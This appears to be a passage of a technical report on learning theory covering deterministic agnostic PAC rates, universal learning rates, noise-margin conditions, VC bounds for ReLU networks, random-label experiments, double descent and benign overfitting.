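In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*, Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) asked whether learning is easier when every input has a fixed label and L* is positive only because the true pattern lies outside the class. "Deterministic" refers to the labels, and the lower bounds also cover randomised learners.

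The answer depends on the diameter K of the class, which is the largest number of inputs on which two of its classifiers disagree. If K is finite, the worst-case excess risk for fixed δ is at most of order K^(1/3)·d^(2/3)/n, up to logarithmic factors, and this rate is the best possible for some classes. The previous bound was of order K/n. With d = 10, K = 10,000 and n = 1,000,000, ignoring constants and logarithms, the new rate is about 0.0001, the old rate is 0.01, and √(d/n) is about 0.003.

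The learner runs ERM but, at every input in the training set, replaces ERM's prediction with the label it saw there. With fixed labels, this makes its predictions correct on the whole sample, so an adversary has to make the unseen inputs hard to predict. Memorising would not help if a biased coin set the label each time an input appeared, because the same input could appear with either label. In the lower bound for fixed labels, the adversary spreads a small probability over many inputs and fixes each one's label with a single flip of a slightly biased coin. The learner then has to detect the direction of the bias from the few of these inputs in its sample.

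The adversary can do this without limit when the class has infinite diameter. For every such class, including half-spaces, the worst-case excess risk is still at least of order 1/√n, and for some of these classes it is of order √(d/n), as with random labels. Fixed labels therefore give a faster rate only if the classifiers in the class differ on a limited number of inputs.

### The rate is settled, but the constants are not

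In the noiseless case with d = 10, the upper and lower bounds on expected error differ by a factor of only about six. The constants are much further apart for high-probability guarantees. The table shows how many examples each proof requires to guarantee at most 1% error with 95% confidence when d = 10 and L* = 0.

| Result | Examples |
|---|---|
| Lower bound for every learner | about 300 |
| SVM, for half-spaces | 3,400 |
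| Every form of ERM | 29,000 |
| Hanneke's vote | 2.9 million |
| Majority of three | 13 billion |

At realistic sample sizes, the general-purpose learners with the optimal rate have much worse guarantees than ERM, even though ERM's rate contains an extra logarithm. That logarithm, ln(n/d), is much smaller than the constant 1800 in the bound for Hanneke's vote. For d = 10 and δ = 0.05, the vote's bound falls below ERM's only when n exceeds about 10⁴³⁰.

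The sizes in the table reflect only what the proofs guarantee, and a learner may do far better. In the example with 200 inputs, three voters had an average error of 0.0014 after 1000 examples, although the theorem gives no information for d = 1 and δ = 0.05 until n exceeds 40 million.

The gap is even wider with noise. The lower bound for the hardest noise level is about 0.17·√(d/n), while the theorem of Mathiasen and colleagues has a constant of 2 × 10⁸ and ln(48/δ) in place of ln(1/δ). For d = 10, L* = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that theorem needs about 3 × 10¹⁹ examples to guarantee an excess risk below 5 percentage points. Hanneke estimated that reducing even his constant of 1800 by more than about a factor of ten would require significant changes to the analysis, and perhaps to the learner itself.

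## How much faster is learning when the distribution is fixed or well behaved?

The optimal rates allow the worst-case distribution to change with n. On a single fixed distribution, the excess risk often falls much faster. In the example of ten equally likely points with biased-coin labels, the worst bias at n = 1000 is β = 0.075. If β is held at that value for every n, a majority vote has an excess risk of about β · Φ(−β√(n/d)), by the normal approximation used earlier. The table compares this with the worst case, 0.17·√(d/n), in which the bias is chosen again for each n.

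| n | Excess risk with the bias fixed at 0.075 | Worst-case excess risk | Bias that causes the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| 1000 | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.075 |
| 10,000 | 0.0007 | 0.005 | 0.024 |
| 100,000 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.0017 | 0.0075 |

At n = 100,000 each point has about 10,000 labels. The favoured label leads by 750 on average, with a standard deviation of 100, so the wrong label is almost never in the majority. The VC rate √(d/n) has fallen only tenfold, from 0.1 to 0.01. It still has the right order for the worst case, which now comes from coins with a tenth of the bias. For each bias, the learning curve (the excess risk as a function of n) comes close to the worst-case curve around one sample size and then falls faster.

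The drop is exponential, as it is for every finite class. Hanneke and Moran give a short proof. Let ε be the smallest positive excess risk of any classifier in the class. ERM can choose a classifier that isn't optimal only if some training error is at least ε/2 away from the corresponding risk. By Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound, this has probability at most

2|H| · e^(−ε²n/2).

For the coins, |H| = 1024 and ε = β/d = 0.0075, which is the excess risk from getting one point wrong. The bound correctly decays exponentially in n, but it is far too large at any particular n and drops below 1 only when n exceeds 270,000. No learner can do better than an exponential rate on every distribution. For example, if a coin favours one side by 2 to 1, any rule that guesses the favoured side from n ≥ 5 flips has an error probability above e^(−n) for at least one of the two possible biases.

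### Exponential and 1/n curves in early experiments

People who train classifiers usually see one learning curve from one data source. Cohn and Tesauro (1990) made an early comparison of such curves with the VC rate in *Can neural networks do better than the Vapnik-Chervonenkis bounds?* They trained small neural networks on noiseless tasks and tested each network on 2048 fresh examples.

In the simplest task, the label was 1 if more than half of 50 binary inputs were 1. In a second version, the inputs were real numbers between 0 and 1, and the label was 1 if their sum exceeded 25. The networks had no hidden units, so each computed a half-space. Cohn and Tesauro trained 20 networks at each sample size from 40 to 500, in steps of 20, and fitted both an exponential curve and a 1/n curve to the average error.

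With binary inputs, the error fell exponentially. The fits were judged against data simulated from each fitted curve with realistic noise, and 94% of the data sets simulated from the 1/n curve matched that curve better than the real data did. With real-valued inputs, the 1/n curve fit better, explaining 99.6% of the variance in the transformed data, against 94.3% for the exponential.

A harder pair of tasks had 26 inputs and used networks with three hidden units. The label was 1 if the last input disagreed with the majority (or threshold) function of the other 25. The error on the real-valued version again fell as 1/n. On the binary version it appeared to fall exponentially, but part of the curve fell more slowly, and the simulated data did not establish whether the decay was exponential. On all four tasks the error stayed below the VC bounds, though on the real-valued ones it was within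 roughly a constant factor of them.

Half-spaces in 50 dimensions have VC dimension 51 with either kind of input, so d can't account for the difference. The finite number of classifiers on binary inputs doesn't explain it either, because it guarantees an exponential curve eventually, but not within 500 examples. A half-space can disagree with the majority function on just one of the 2⁵⁰ possible inputs, so the smallest positive error is about 10⁻¹⁵, and the argument for finite classes applies only with more than 10¹⁵ examples.

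Theories from statistical physics had predicted exponential learning curves when a wide gap in error separates the perfect classifiers from the next best. Cohn and Tesauro (1992), in *How Tight Are the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Bounds?*, found no evidence of such a gap in the tasks with exponential curves. Their earlier paper suggested that training might tend not to produce the nearly perfect classifiers, which would have the same effect as a gap.

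The input distribution can also change the shape of the learning curve for the same learner. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) shows this for a simple model of a learner. The learner's error falls exponentially with n when a finite number of inputs are equally likely, but only as a power of n when their probabilities follow Zipf's law, under which the kth most common input has probability proportional to a negative power of k.

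A learner that memorises labels behaves the same way. With 1000 equally likely inputs, the probability that the learner hasn't seen a fresh input before is 37% after 1000 examples and 0.005% after 10,000. With infinitely many inputs, whose probabilities are proportional to 1/k², the figures are 2.2% and 0.7%. The second distribution is easier at 1000 examples and harder at 10,000, so which of two fixed distributions is easier can depend on the number of examples.

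### Universal rates without noise

Bousquet and colleagues turned the study of fixed distributions into a general theory. A class has universal rate R(n) if a single learner satisfies

E[L(A(S))] ≤ C · R(cn) for all n

on every noiseless distribution, where the positive constants C and c may depend on the distribution. The VC guarantee has the same form, but with constants that must work for all distributions at once.

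"A Theory of Universal Learning" proves that the optimal universal rate for a class with at least three classifiers can only be e^(−n), 1/n, or arbitrarily slow. Arbitrarily slow means that no rate holds on every distribution, as in Devroye's theorem on the class of all classifiers. No class has an optimal universal rate of 1/n² or 1/√n.

Whether a class has an exponential rate depends on a structure from online learning, where a learner predicts labels one at a time. This structure, called a Littlestone tree, is a binary tree whose nodes are inputs. Each input has one branch for label 0 and one for label 1, and each branch leads to another input. For every finite path from the root, some classifier in the class must agree with all the labels along that path. Unlike in a shattered set, where the inputs are fixed in advance, the next input in the tree may depend on the labels so far.

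Thresholds on the real line have an infinite Littlestone tree, which works like a binary search. The first input is 1/2. If its label is 1, the cut-off is at most 1/2, so the next input is 1/4. If its label is 0, the next input is 3/4. Another input always fits between the remaining bounds, so the search can continue forever.

Thresholds on the natural numbers have no such tree. If the root is 1000 and its label is 1, the cut-off is at most 1000, so only finitely many classifiers remain and that branch must end. The same holds for any root. A larger root allows a deeper tree, but no tree is infinite. These thresholds have an exponential universal rate, while thresholds on the real line have the rate 1/n, although both classes have d = 1.

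If a class has no infinite Littlestone tree, there is a strategy for predicting labels one at a time that makes only finitely many mistakes on any sequence consistent with the class. Bousquet and colleagues derive it from the theory of infinite two-player games. On random data the strategy eventually reaches zero error, but the time this takes is random and can be very long. The learner therefore runs the strategy on many separate batches of examples and takes a majority vote. If the batches are long enough for most runs to succeed, the vote fails only when an unusually large share of runs go wrong, and the probability of that falls exponentially with the number of batches. A suitable batch length depends on the unknown distribution, so the learner has to estimate it from the data.

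An infinite tree, however, lets an adversary build a distribution with error of order 1/n. The adversary chooses a path down the tree by coin flips and gives the inputs on it probabilities p₁, p₂, … that fall so steeply that each is larger than all the later ones combined. When n = 1/p_k, there is a probability of at least about e^(−2), or 0.135, that the sample contains neither the kth input nor any later one. The sample then doesn't reveal the kth coin flip, so any learner mislabels that input half the time. Its expected error is therefore at least about 0.07/n. The steep fall matters because a later input would show which branch the path took at the kth input, and hence its label.

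### Classes that no single sample size can handle

A VC-Littlestone tree, or VCL tree, combines this structure with shattering. Its root holds one input, each node on the second level holds two, each node on the third holds three, and so on. A node with k inputs has 2^k branches, one for each labelling of those inputs, and again every finite path must agree with some classifier in the class. A class of finite VC dimension d has no infinite VCL tree, since it can't produce all labellings of the d + 1 inputs at a node on level d + 1. The class of all classifiers on an infinite set has one.

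If a class has an infinite VCL tree, the adversary can spread probability q over a node with so many inputs that a sample of n examples misses most of them. The error is then of order q, which can be far above 1/n, and by using deeper nodes the adversary can make the error fall arbitrarily slowly. If the class has no such tree, a learner can eventually rule out at least one labelling for every group of k inputs, for some k that depends on the distribution. The class then behaves like one of VC dimension k − 1, and predicting with the one-inclusion graph gives an error of order 1/n.

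A class can have infinite VC dimension without having an infinite VCL tree. Bousquet and colleagues divide the inputs into separate blocks of 1, 2, 3, … inputs. Each classifier assigns label 1 to some inputs in a single block and label 0 to everything else. The class shatters every block, so its VC dimension is infinite and its worst-case error never improves with n. But once the learner sees a label 1, only the finitely many classifiers for that block remain possible, so the universal rate is exponential.

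ERM doesn't always achieve the best universal rate. Hanneke and Xu (2024), in *Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization*, found that for classes on which ERM succeeds at all, the least favourable ERM rule learns at one of four rates: e^(−n), 1/n, ln(n)/n or arbitrarily slow. The exponential rate occurs only for finite classes, and arbitrarily slow rates occur only for classes of infinite VC dimension.

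For thresholds on the natural numbers, ERM can fail to achieve the exponential rate that another learner achieves. Suppose every label is 0 and the inputs 1, 2, 3, … have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. A form of ERM that puts the cut-off just above the largest input it has seen errs on all larger inputs, so its expected error after n examples is about 0.72/n. A learner that predicts 0 until it has seen a 1 makes no errors. For half-spaces in the plane, the least favourable form of ERM has the rate ln(n)/n, so the extra logarithmic factor in ERM's worst-case rate can remain even when the distribution is fixed.

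### One distribution that stays hard

The coin-flip argument on a tree shows that the error averaged over paths is of order 1/n at certain sample sizes. The proof must still find one path on which the error is large at infinitely many of those sample sizes. Antos and Lugosi warn that this kind of step can fail. They consider classifiers that assign the label 1 to a single positive integer, which is drawn at random from a fixed distribution. Every learner's error, averaged over that draw, is at least a constant times (n + 2)^(−5/2), yet some learner's error falls exponentially for every fixed integer. The average at each n comes from integers that the sample is likely to have missed, and these change as n grows.

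The step works if, at infinitely many n, the largest error in the family is at most a constant multiple of the average. This holds in the coin-flip argument because the error counted at the kth input never exceeds p_k and its average is a fixed fraction of p_k.

Antos and Lugosi check the same condition for the earlier example of thresholds on k separate lines. The part of the error they count never exceeds 2k/(n + 1) and averages about k/(2n) when the cut-offs are random, so its upper limit is about four times its average. Every learner therefore has fixed cut-offs for which its expected error exceeds, say, 0.49·k/n for infinitely many n. The worst-case bound is k/n, so letting the distribution change with n can increase the error by at most a factor of about two at those sample sizes.

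The bound carries over to any class that can cut k separate curves at independently chosen points. The value of k is p for half-spaces in p dimensions, 2p for axis-aligned boxes, and mp for neural networks with one hidden layer of m threshold units. With k = 10, the error is at least 1/n on more than 45% of samples, again for infinitely many n. Bousquet and colleagues later replaced d in such bounds with a dimension based on VCL trees, which they call the VCL dimension.

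### Universal rates with noise

In January 2026, Hanneke and Moran completed the theory for noisy labels. They prove that every class with at least two classifiers has one of four optimal rates for the excess risk:

- e^(−n), if the class is finite;
- e^(−o(n)), if it is infinite but has no infinite Littlestone tree;
- o(n^(−1/2)), if it has an infinite Littlestone tree but no infinite VCL tree;
- arbitrarily slow, if it has an infinite VCL tree.

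The rate e^(−o(n)) is just short of exponential. A learner can achieve e^(−n/ln n), for example, or a rate even closer to exponential, but for every learner there is a distribution on which the excess risk isn't exponentially small. The rate o(n^(−1/2)) means that √n times the excess risk tends to zero on every distribution. This convergence can be very slow, so no learner achieves a fixed rate such as n^(−0.51) on all distributions.

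| Class | VC dimension | Worst case, noiseless | Universal, noiseless | Universal, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All labellings of ten points | 10 | 1/n | e^(−n) | e^(−n) |
| Thresholds on the natural numbers | 1 | 1/n | e^(−n) | e^(−o(n)) |
| Thresholds on the real line | 1 | 1/n | 1/n | o(n^(−1/2)) |
| Labellings of one finite block at a time | infinite | no improvement | e^(−n) | e^(−o(n)) |
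| All classifiers on the real line | infinite | no improvement | arbitrarily slow | arbitrarily slow |

Without noise, a single distribution can keep the error at the worst-case order 1/n for infinitely many n, but when there is noise, no class of finite VC dimension has a single distribution that can keep a good learner's excess risk at the order √(d/n).

The reason is easiest to see for ERM when the class contains a best classifier. Let h* be the best classifier that disagrees least often with ERM's choice ĥ, and let r be the share of inputs on which they disagree. ERM's excess risk is at most the error in estimating the difference between their risks from the sample. Since the two classifiers agree on all other inputs, that error is of order

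√(d·r/n),

up to a logarithm of 1/r. On a fixed distribution, r tends to zero as n grows. Up to small disagreements, a class of finite VC dimension contains only finitely many different classifiers, and ERM eventually rules out all those that are clearly worse than the best. The excess risk thus falls faster than 1/√n. With biased coins, the adversary prevents this by weakening the bias as n grows.

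Hanneke and Moran's learner also has to handle distributions on which some classifier outside the class has lower risk than every classifier in it. For these, it can fall back on a method whose risk approaches that of the best possible classifier. The learner's excess risk then eventually becomes negative, because L* is the lowest risk within the class.

### Why universal rates give no guarantee at a given n

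A universal rate describes what happens eventually. Suppose a learner guesses labels by coin flip until it has a million examples, then switches to an optimal method. Its universal rate is still optimal, because a large enough constant C makes the bound hold for the first million sample sizes.

In the biased-coin example, the exponent grows like β²n/(2d), so with a bias of 0.0075 instead of 0.075, the exponential drop begins at a sample size 100 times larger. Someone with 1000 examples who doesn't know the bias cannot tell from the universal rate whether the error will be 2% or practically zero. The size of a finite class also affects only the constants, as Høgsgaard and colleagues note for predictions under squared error. Classes of 500 and 500,000 functions both have an exponential universal rate, although the larger class may need many more examples before its error starts to fall exponentially.

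To guarantee excess risk below the VC bound at a given n, we have to assume something that rules out the hard distributions.

### Requiring a noise margin

The biased coins are hard because the two labels are almost equally common at every point. Massart and Nédélec study what happens when this is impossible. Let η(x) be the probability that input x has label 1. Their condition is that

|2η(x) − 1| ≥ γ for every input x,

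where the noise margin γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.3, the labels at every input split at least 65 to 35. A margin of 1 means no noise, and a margin of 0 allows any distribution. (This margin concerns label probabilities, unlike the margin of an SVM, which is a distance between inputs.) They also assume at first that the class contains the classifier that predicts the more likely label at every input. No classifier of any kind has a lower risk.

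Under these conditions, ERM's expected excess risk is at most a constant times

(d/(nγ)) · (1 + ln(nγ²/d)) when γ > √(d/n),

and at most a constant times √(d/n) for smaller margins. For every class with d ≥ 2 and every n ≥ d, no learner can guarantee less than a constant times the smaller of d/(nγ) and √(d/n).

The upper bound comes from the same comparison between ĥ and h*. Wherever they disagree, ĥ predicts the less likely label, and this adds at least γ to its error there. If the excess risk is ε, they can disagree on a share of at most r = ε/γ of the inputs. Putting this into √(d·r/n) gives, apart from the logarithm and constants,

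ε ≤ √(dε/(nγ)), and therefore ε ≤ d/(nγ).

Under a margin condition, a classifier with small excess risk is similar to the best classifier in the class. The difference between their risks is then easier to estimate, which forces the excess risk down further. Without a margin, two classifiers can have almost the same risk and still disagree on a large share of the inputs.

At γ = √(d/n), the rate d/(nγ) equals √(d/n) and the logarithm is zero, so the bound exactly matches the general one. The hardest coins have margins just below this value. For d = 10 and n = 1000, the value is 0.1, so a guaranteed margin of 0.05 would not exclude them.

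With a larger margin, the adversary has to return to the noiseless construction, which has one common point and d − 1 rare ones. Each rare point now has the smallest allowed bias, γ, and a small probability p. About np examples land on each rare point, and the majority label there is unreliable as long as npγ² is not much above 1, so the adversary's best choice is p of order 1/(nγ²). Each wrong label adds pγ to the excess risk, which is of order 1/(nγ), so the total over the d − 1 points is of order d/(nγ). For d = 10 and n = 1000, the construction gives the following figures.

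| Margin γ | Split of the labels at the hard points | Probability of each hard point | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.075 | 53.8 to 46.2 | 0.1 | 0.017 |
| 0.1 | 55 to 45 | 0.1 | 0.016 |
| 0.3 | 65 to 35 | 0.016 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 | 75 to 25 | 0.005 | 0.003 |
| 1 | 100 to 0 | 0.001 | 0.0017 |

For margins γ up to 0.1, the construction has ten equally likely hard points and no common point. At γ = 1, it becomes the noiseless construction with p = 1/n. The margin excludes the hardest distributions but does not make learning exponentially fast, because the adversary can still change p with n.

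The logarithm in the upper bound is unavoidable for half-spaces in two or more dimensions. Half-spaces can separate any few points from the rest of a much larger set, so the adversary can hide the points with unusual labels among many others. The class of all labellings of d points has no larger set to hide them in, so the logarithm disappears.

A noise margin can help even when there is a lot of noise. If labels split 75 to 25 at every input, then L* = 25%, and bounds that depend on L* give a rate √(L*·d/n) of 0.005 for d = 10 and n = 100,000. The margin γ is 0.5, so d/(nγ) is 0.0002, ignoring constants and the logarithm. Massart and Nédélec point out that the distributions behind the lower bound in terms of L* have label probabilities arbitrarily close to one half. Nearly tied labels slow learning much more than label noise at a fixed rate well below one half.

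If the class does not contain the best possible classifier, the guarantee weakens. Suppose that classifier errs on 20% of inputs and the best in the class errs on 25%. Massart and Nédélec's bound then allows ERM's risk to exceed 20% by twice the 5-point difference, plus a term that shrinks with n. Even with unlimited data, the bound allows a risk of 30%, which is 5 percentage points above the best in the class. They note that any factor above 1 could replace the 2, but the other term would then have a larger constant. The general VC guarantee has no such remainder because it compares ERM only with the best classifier in the class.

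### Tsybakov's milder condition

A fixed margin at every input is a strong assumption. If the probability of label 1 rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as some measurement increases, it passes through one half somewhere, and no positive margin holds there. Alexandre Tsybakov's condition allows this as long as nearly tied inputs are uncommon. In Massart and Nédélec's form, a classifier that disagrees with the best one on a share r of inputs must have an excess risk of at least

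(γr)^θ

for some θ ≥ 1. The fixed margin implies the condition with θ = 1. A larger θ permits more near-ties.

For example, suppose the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and input x has label 1 with probability x. The best threshold is 1/2. Moving it by r changes the prediction on a share r of the inputs, but most of these changes add little risk because the labels near 1/2 are almost balanced. The excess risk is r², so the condition holds with γ = 1 and θ = 2.

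Repeating the earlier calculation with r = ε^(1/θ)/γ gives an excess risk of order

(d/(nγ))^(θ/(2θ − 1)),

again up to a logarithm. For θ = 1 this is the rate d/(nγ), for θ = 2 it falls as n^(−2/3), and as θ grows it approaches n^(−1/2). In the threshold example, going from 1000 to a million examples divides the rate by 100, compared with about 32 for the general VC rate and 1000 for the noiseless one.

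Unlike universal rates, these bounds hold at every n with the same constants for all distributions that satisfy the condition. But the user must know γ and θ, or at least bounds on them, to calculate the guarantee. When few inputs repeat, a sample contains little direct evidence about how balanced the labels are at each input. Someone who sees an input once, with label 1, cannot tell whether that label appears there 55% or 95% of the time.

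## What does the bound say about networks that can fit any labels?

The guarantees so far, including the faster ones under a noise margin, are useful only when n is much larger than d. For neural networks, d is often larger than n, and many such networks still predict well even though the VC bound puts no useful limit on their error.

A neural network passes an input through layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and adds a constant. The most common kind, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), then replaces any negative result with 0. Training adjusts the weights and constants, which are called the network's parameters. The class H contains every classifier that a fixed arrangement of units can produce as its parameters vary.

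### The VC dimension of a ReLU network

Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, proved that a ReLU network with W parameters in L layers has a VC dimension of at most order W·L·ln W. They also constructed networks whose VC dimension is of order W·L·ln(W/L), so an upper bound that holds for all networks of a given size cannot be much lower. A particular architecture may still have a smaller VC dimension.

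The VC dimension can exceed the number of parameters because one parameter can store many labels. In the construction, the shattered points form a grid, and one parameter per row stores that row's labels as binary digits. The first layer selects the parameter for the input's row, and the later layers extract its digits. More layers can extract more digits, so d grows with depth.

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained several networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. One was a plain network with three hidden layers of 512 units. VC dimension applies to problems with two labels, so suppose we give this network a single output and train it only to separate animals from vehicles. It then has W = 1.73 million parameters in L = 4 layers.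 Ignoring constants and logarithms, its VC dimension d is about W·L, or 6.9 million, so with n = 50,000 training images √(d/n) is about 12. Excess risk can never exceed 1, so the bound is vacuous, meaning that it guarantees nothing better than random guessing. The explicit formula of Bartlett and colleagues allows d to be as large as 116 million, which would make √(d/n) about 48.

These figures use upper limits on the VC dimension d. The true value could be lower, but it is at least 2353, because each image enters the network as 2352 numbers and the network can reproduce any half-space in 2352 dimensions. One unit computes the weighted sum and the later layers pass it on. The explicit bound for ERM from the start of this report increases with d, and at d = 2353 and δ = 0.05 it is already 0.63, while the excess risk of a coin flip is at most 0.5.

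### Training on random labels

In the experiment that made this problem famous, Zhang and colleagues replaced every training label in CIFAR-10 with a random one and retrained the same networks with the same settings. Two of the designs, Inception and AlexNet, are convolutional, meaning they apply the same small filters at every position in the image. The table gives the results without the usual methods for reducing overfitting. With the true labels, all five networks fitted 100% of the training set.

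| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small Inception without batch normalisation | 1,649,402 | 82.00% | 100% | 10.12% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
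| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

Random labels have no relation to the images, so test accuracy stays at the 10% that guessing would give. Training took only a small constant factor longer than with true labels. The networks could even fit images made of random noise. On ImageNet, which has 1,281,167 training images in 1000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels and had a test accuracy of 0.11%. With the true labels, it fitted 99.53% and had a test accuracy of 59.80%.

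A bound that depends only on n, d and δ gives the same value for true and random labels, although the small Inception network errs on 14% of test images when trained on the first and 90% when trained on the second. Nor can it explain why architectures differ. The small Inception network and the plain network with three hidden layers have similar numbers of parameters and both fit the training set perfectly, but their test errors on the true labels are 14% and 48%. Inception has more layers, so the upper limit on its d is if anything higher.

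### How large a VC dimension the experiment demonstrates

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the networks have enough capacity to "shatter the training data". The experiment doesn't prove this, because shattering the 50,000 images would require fitting all 10^50,000 possible labellings, and they tried only a few.

Fitting even one random labelling is still strong evidence of a large VC dimension. If we merge the ten classes into two groups of five, the random labels become fair coin flips. If the network could produce no more than 5% of the 2^50,000 two-label labellings, it would fail to fit a random one at least 95% of the time. A perfect fit therefore suggests that it can produce more than 5% of them. By Sauer's lemma, a class of VC dimension d produces at most as many labellings of the images as there are subsets of d or fewer images. Subsets of fewer than about 24,800 images make up less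 than 5% of all subsets, so we can be 95% confident that d is at least about 24,800. The argument behind the lemma also shows that the network shatters some set of that many training images, but not which set. At d = 24,800 the explicit bound is 1.3.

Zhang and colleagues do prove shattering for a different kind of network, one with a single hidden layer of n units. Its 2n + k weights, where k is the number of inputs, are enough to fit any labels on any n distinct images, which comes to 102,352 weights for CIFAR-10. The proof projects the images onto a line on which no two coincide, and makes one ReLU unit switch on just before each image. Each image along the line then activates one more unit than the last, and the weight of that unit can be set to fit that image's label without affecting the earlier ones. The plain networks in the table have more than ten times as many parameters, but only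 512 units in each hidden layer, so this proof doesn't cover them.

### A hard distribution made from photographs

Random labels turn CIFAR-10 into a hard distribution much like the noiseless ones built earlier. Suppose the 50,000 training images are equally likely and each keeps the random label it received in the experiment. The trained network labels all of them correctly, so L* = 0. A learner given 25,000 random draws from these images will see about 39% of them. On the other 61%, any learner errs 90% of the time, averaged over the random labels. Its expected error is therefore about 55%, all of which is excess risk. The argument requires only that the network can fit nearly all random labellings, not every possible one.

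If each image instead received a new random label every time it appeared, the problem would resemble the fair coins discussed earlier. Every classifier would have a risk of 90%, so no learner would have any excess risk. We can't tell from the training set which case it came from, because each image appears in it only once. If the labels change each time, a network that fits this training set perfectly has a generalisation gap of about 90 percentage points. With fixed labels, a learner that fits its 25,000 draws has a gap of about 55 points.

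### Why low test error contradicts no theorem

The small Inception network's 14% test error on the true labels is compatible with both the upper and the lower bound. The upper bound is above 1, so any error rate satisfies it. The lower bound requires only that each learner does badly on some distribution. Correctly labelled photographs are evidently not such a distribution for networks trained this way, though randomly labelled ones are.

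Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that a class too rich for a guarantee covering every distribution may still work well on distributions that suit it. The VC theorems don't imply that a class with a large d will perform poorly on the task at hand. That inference was a common statistical intuition, and a standard textbook warned that a model with no training errors would typically generalise poorly.

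In the earlier example of 1000 inputs, d was twice n, yet the learner that predicted 1 on every unseen input made no errors when all the labels were 1. It succeeded because of how it chose among the many classifiers that fit the sample, and d does not depend on that choice.

Sterkenburg and colleagues explain why the VC bound does not become small when H is restricted to the classifiers that training can reach. Networks usually learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which changes the parameters in small steps to reduce the training error. If SGD could reach only a simple subset of H, the VC bound for that subset could be small. But the same training method reached classifiers that fit random labels, so the set of classifiers it can reach is also very rich.

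Another candidate was explicit regularisation, meaning techniques that discourage complicated fits, such as weight decay, which penalises large weights, and dropout, which switches off random units during training. With both in use, the larger Inception network still fitted 91.18% of ImageNet's random labels. On CIFAR-10 with the true labels, the small Inception network's test accuracy fell only from 89.05% to 85.75% without weight decay and random cropping of images. These techniques help, but they don't account for most of the network's accuracy.

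Bapu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Architecture Independent Generalization Bounds for Overparametrized Deep ReLU Networks*, compare the VC dimension to the size of a bottle and the data to the fluid in it, where one litre remains one litre even in a 50-litre bottle. The analogy fits the upper bound well, since the bound depends on the bottle and not on its contents. But it leaves out the training method, which also affects the test error when many classifiers fit the same data.

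### Fitting wrong labels

A perfect fit is harder to understand when some of the training labels are wrong. Zhang and colleagues also trained networks with only a fraction of the labels randomised. The networks fitted the whole training set however large that fraction was, while their test error rose steadily towards 90% as it grew. They had memorised the wrong labels and still learned the pattern in the correct ones.

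Uniform convergence can't give a tight bound for networks that can fit any labels. Suppose noise gives every classifier a risk of at least 10%. A network that fits every training label has no training errors, so its generalisation gap is at least 10 percentage points, no matter how many examples it has. The VC proof doubles the largest gap in the class, so it cannot give a bound below 20 points, even though the network's excess risk may be close to zero.

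### Double descent

In the textbook account, test error follows a U-shaped curve as a model class grows. It first falls because the class can express more of the pattern, then rises because the class also fits the noise. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, extended the curve to much larger models and found that the error fell again.

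In one experiment they used networks with a random, fixed first layer and trained only the N output-layer weights, on 10,000 handwritten digits from MNIST. When several settings of the weights fitted the data equally well, they chose the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. As N grew, test error followed the U-shaped curve up to a peak at N = 10,000, where the network first had enough weights to fit every label. At the peak, the network classified digits no better than guessing. As N grew further, the error fell again, eventually below the lowest point of the U.

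Belkin and colleagues attribute this to the size of the weights. At the peak, the network has barely enough freedom to fit the data and often needs very large weights. Adding features creates more ways to fit the same data, and the solution with the smallest weights becomes smaller and smoother. In a toy problem with ten points on a curve, the rescaled size of the weights fell from about 695 with 40 features to about 159 with 4000. The VC dimension keeps growing with N, so the bound gets worse even though the network improves.

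The same pattern appeared in a network with both layers trained on 4000 images of digits. The peak came at about 40,000 parameters, one for each combination of image and class. A network of that size has only about 50 hidden units. Random forests, which average many decision trees, also showed the pattern.

Small weights can't be the whole explanation. Zhang and colleagues fitted MNIST exactly with a kernel method, which is linear regression on a very large set of features, and took the solution with the smallest weights. Its test error was 1.2%. Preprocessing the images with a wavelet transform lowered the error to 0.6% but increased the size of the weights from about 220 to 390.

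Double descent also depends on the setting. *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021) cites experiments by Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues in which the effect was strongest with added label noise and weaker when training stopped early. A typical demonstration, reproduced in *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024), uses CIFAR-10 with 15% of the training labels deliberately made wrong. According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), the second descent generally does not appear in studies of how language and vision models improve with size. Sterkenburg and colleagues also mention a criticism by Alicia Curth and colleagues, who found that for several simpler methods the curve becomes U-shaped again if we count effective parameters instead of all parameters. That analysis doesn't cover deep networks.

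Explaining the peak and second descent is a separate problem from explaining how a model can fit noise without harm. *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* (2023) estimates that we understand about 95% of double descent, but describes the harmless fitting of noise as still unexplained.

### When fitting the noise is harmless

The clearest results on this question concern linear regression, where the learner predicts a number and the loss is the squared error. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) studies the case with more parameters than examples. Many parameter settings then fit all the noisy training values exactly, and the learner takes the one with the smallest sum of squared parameters. Overfitting is benign if the excess risk of this solution is still close to zero.

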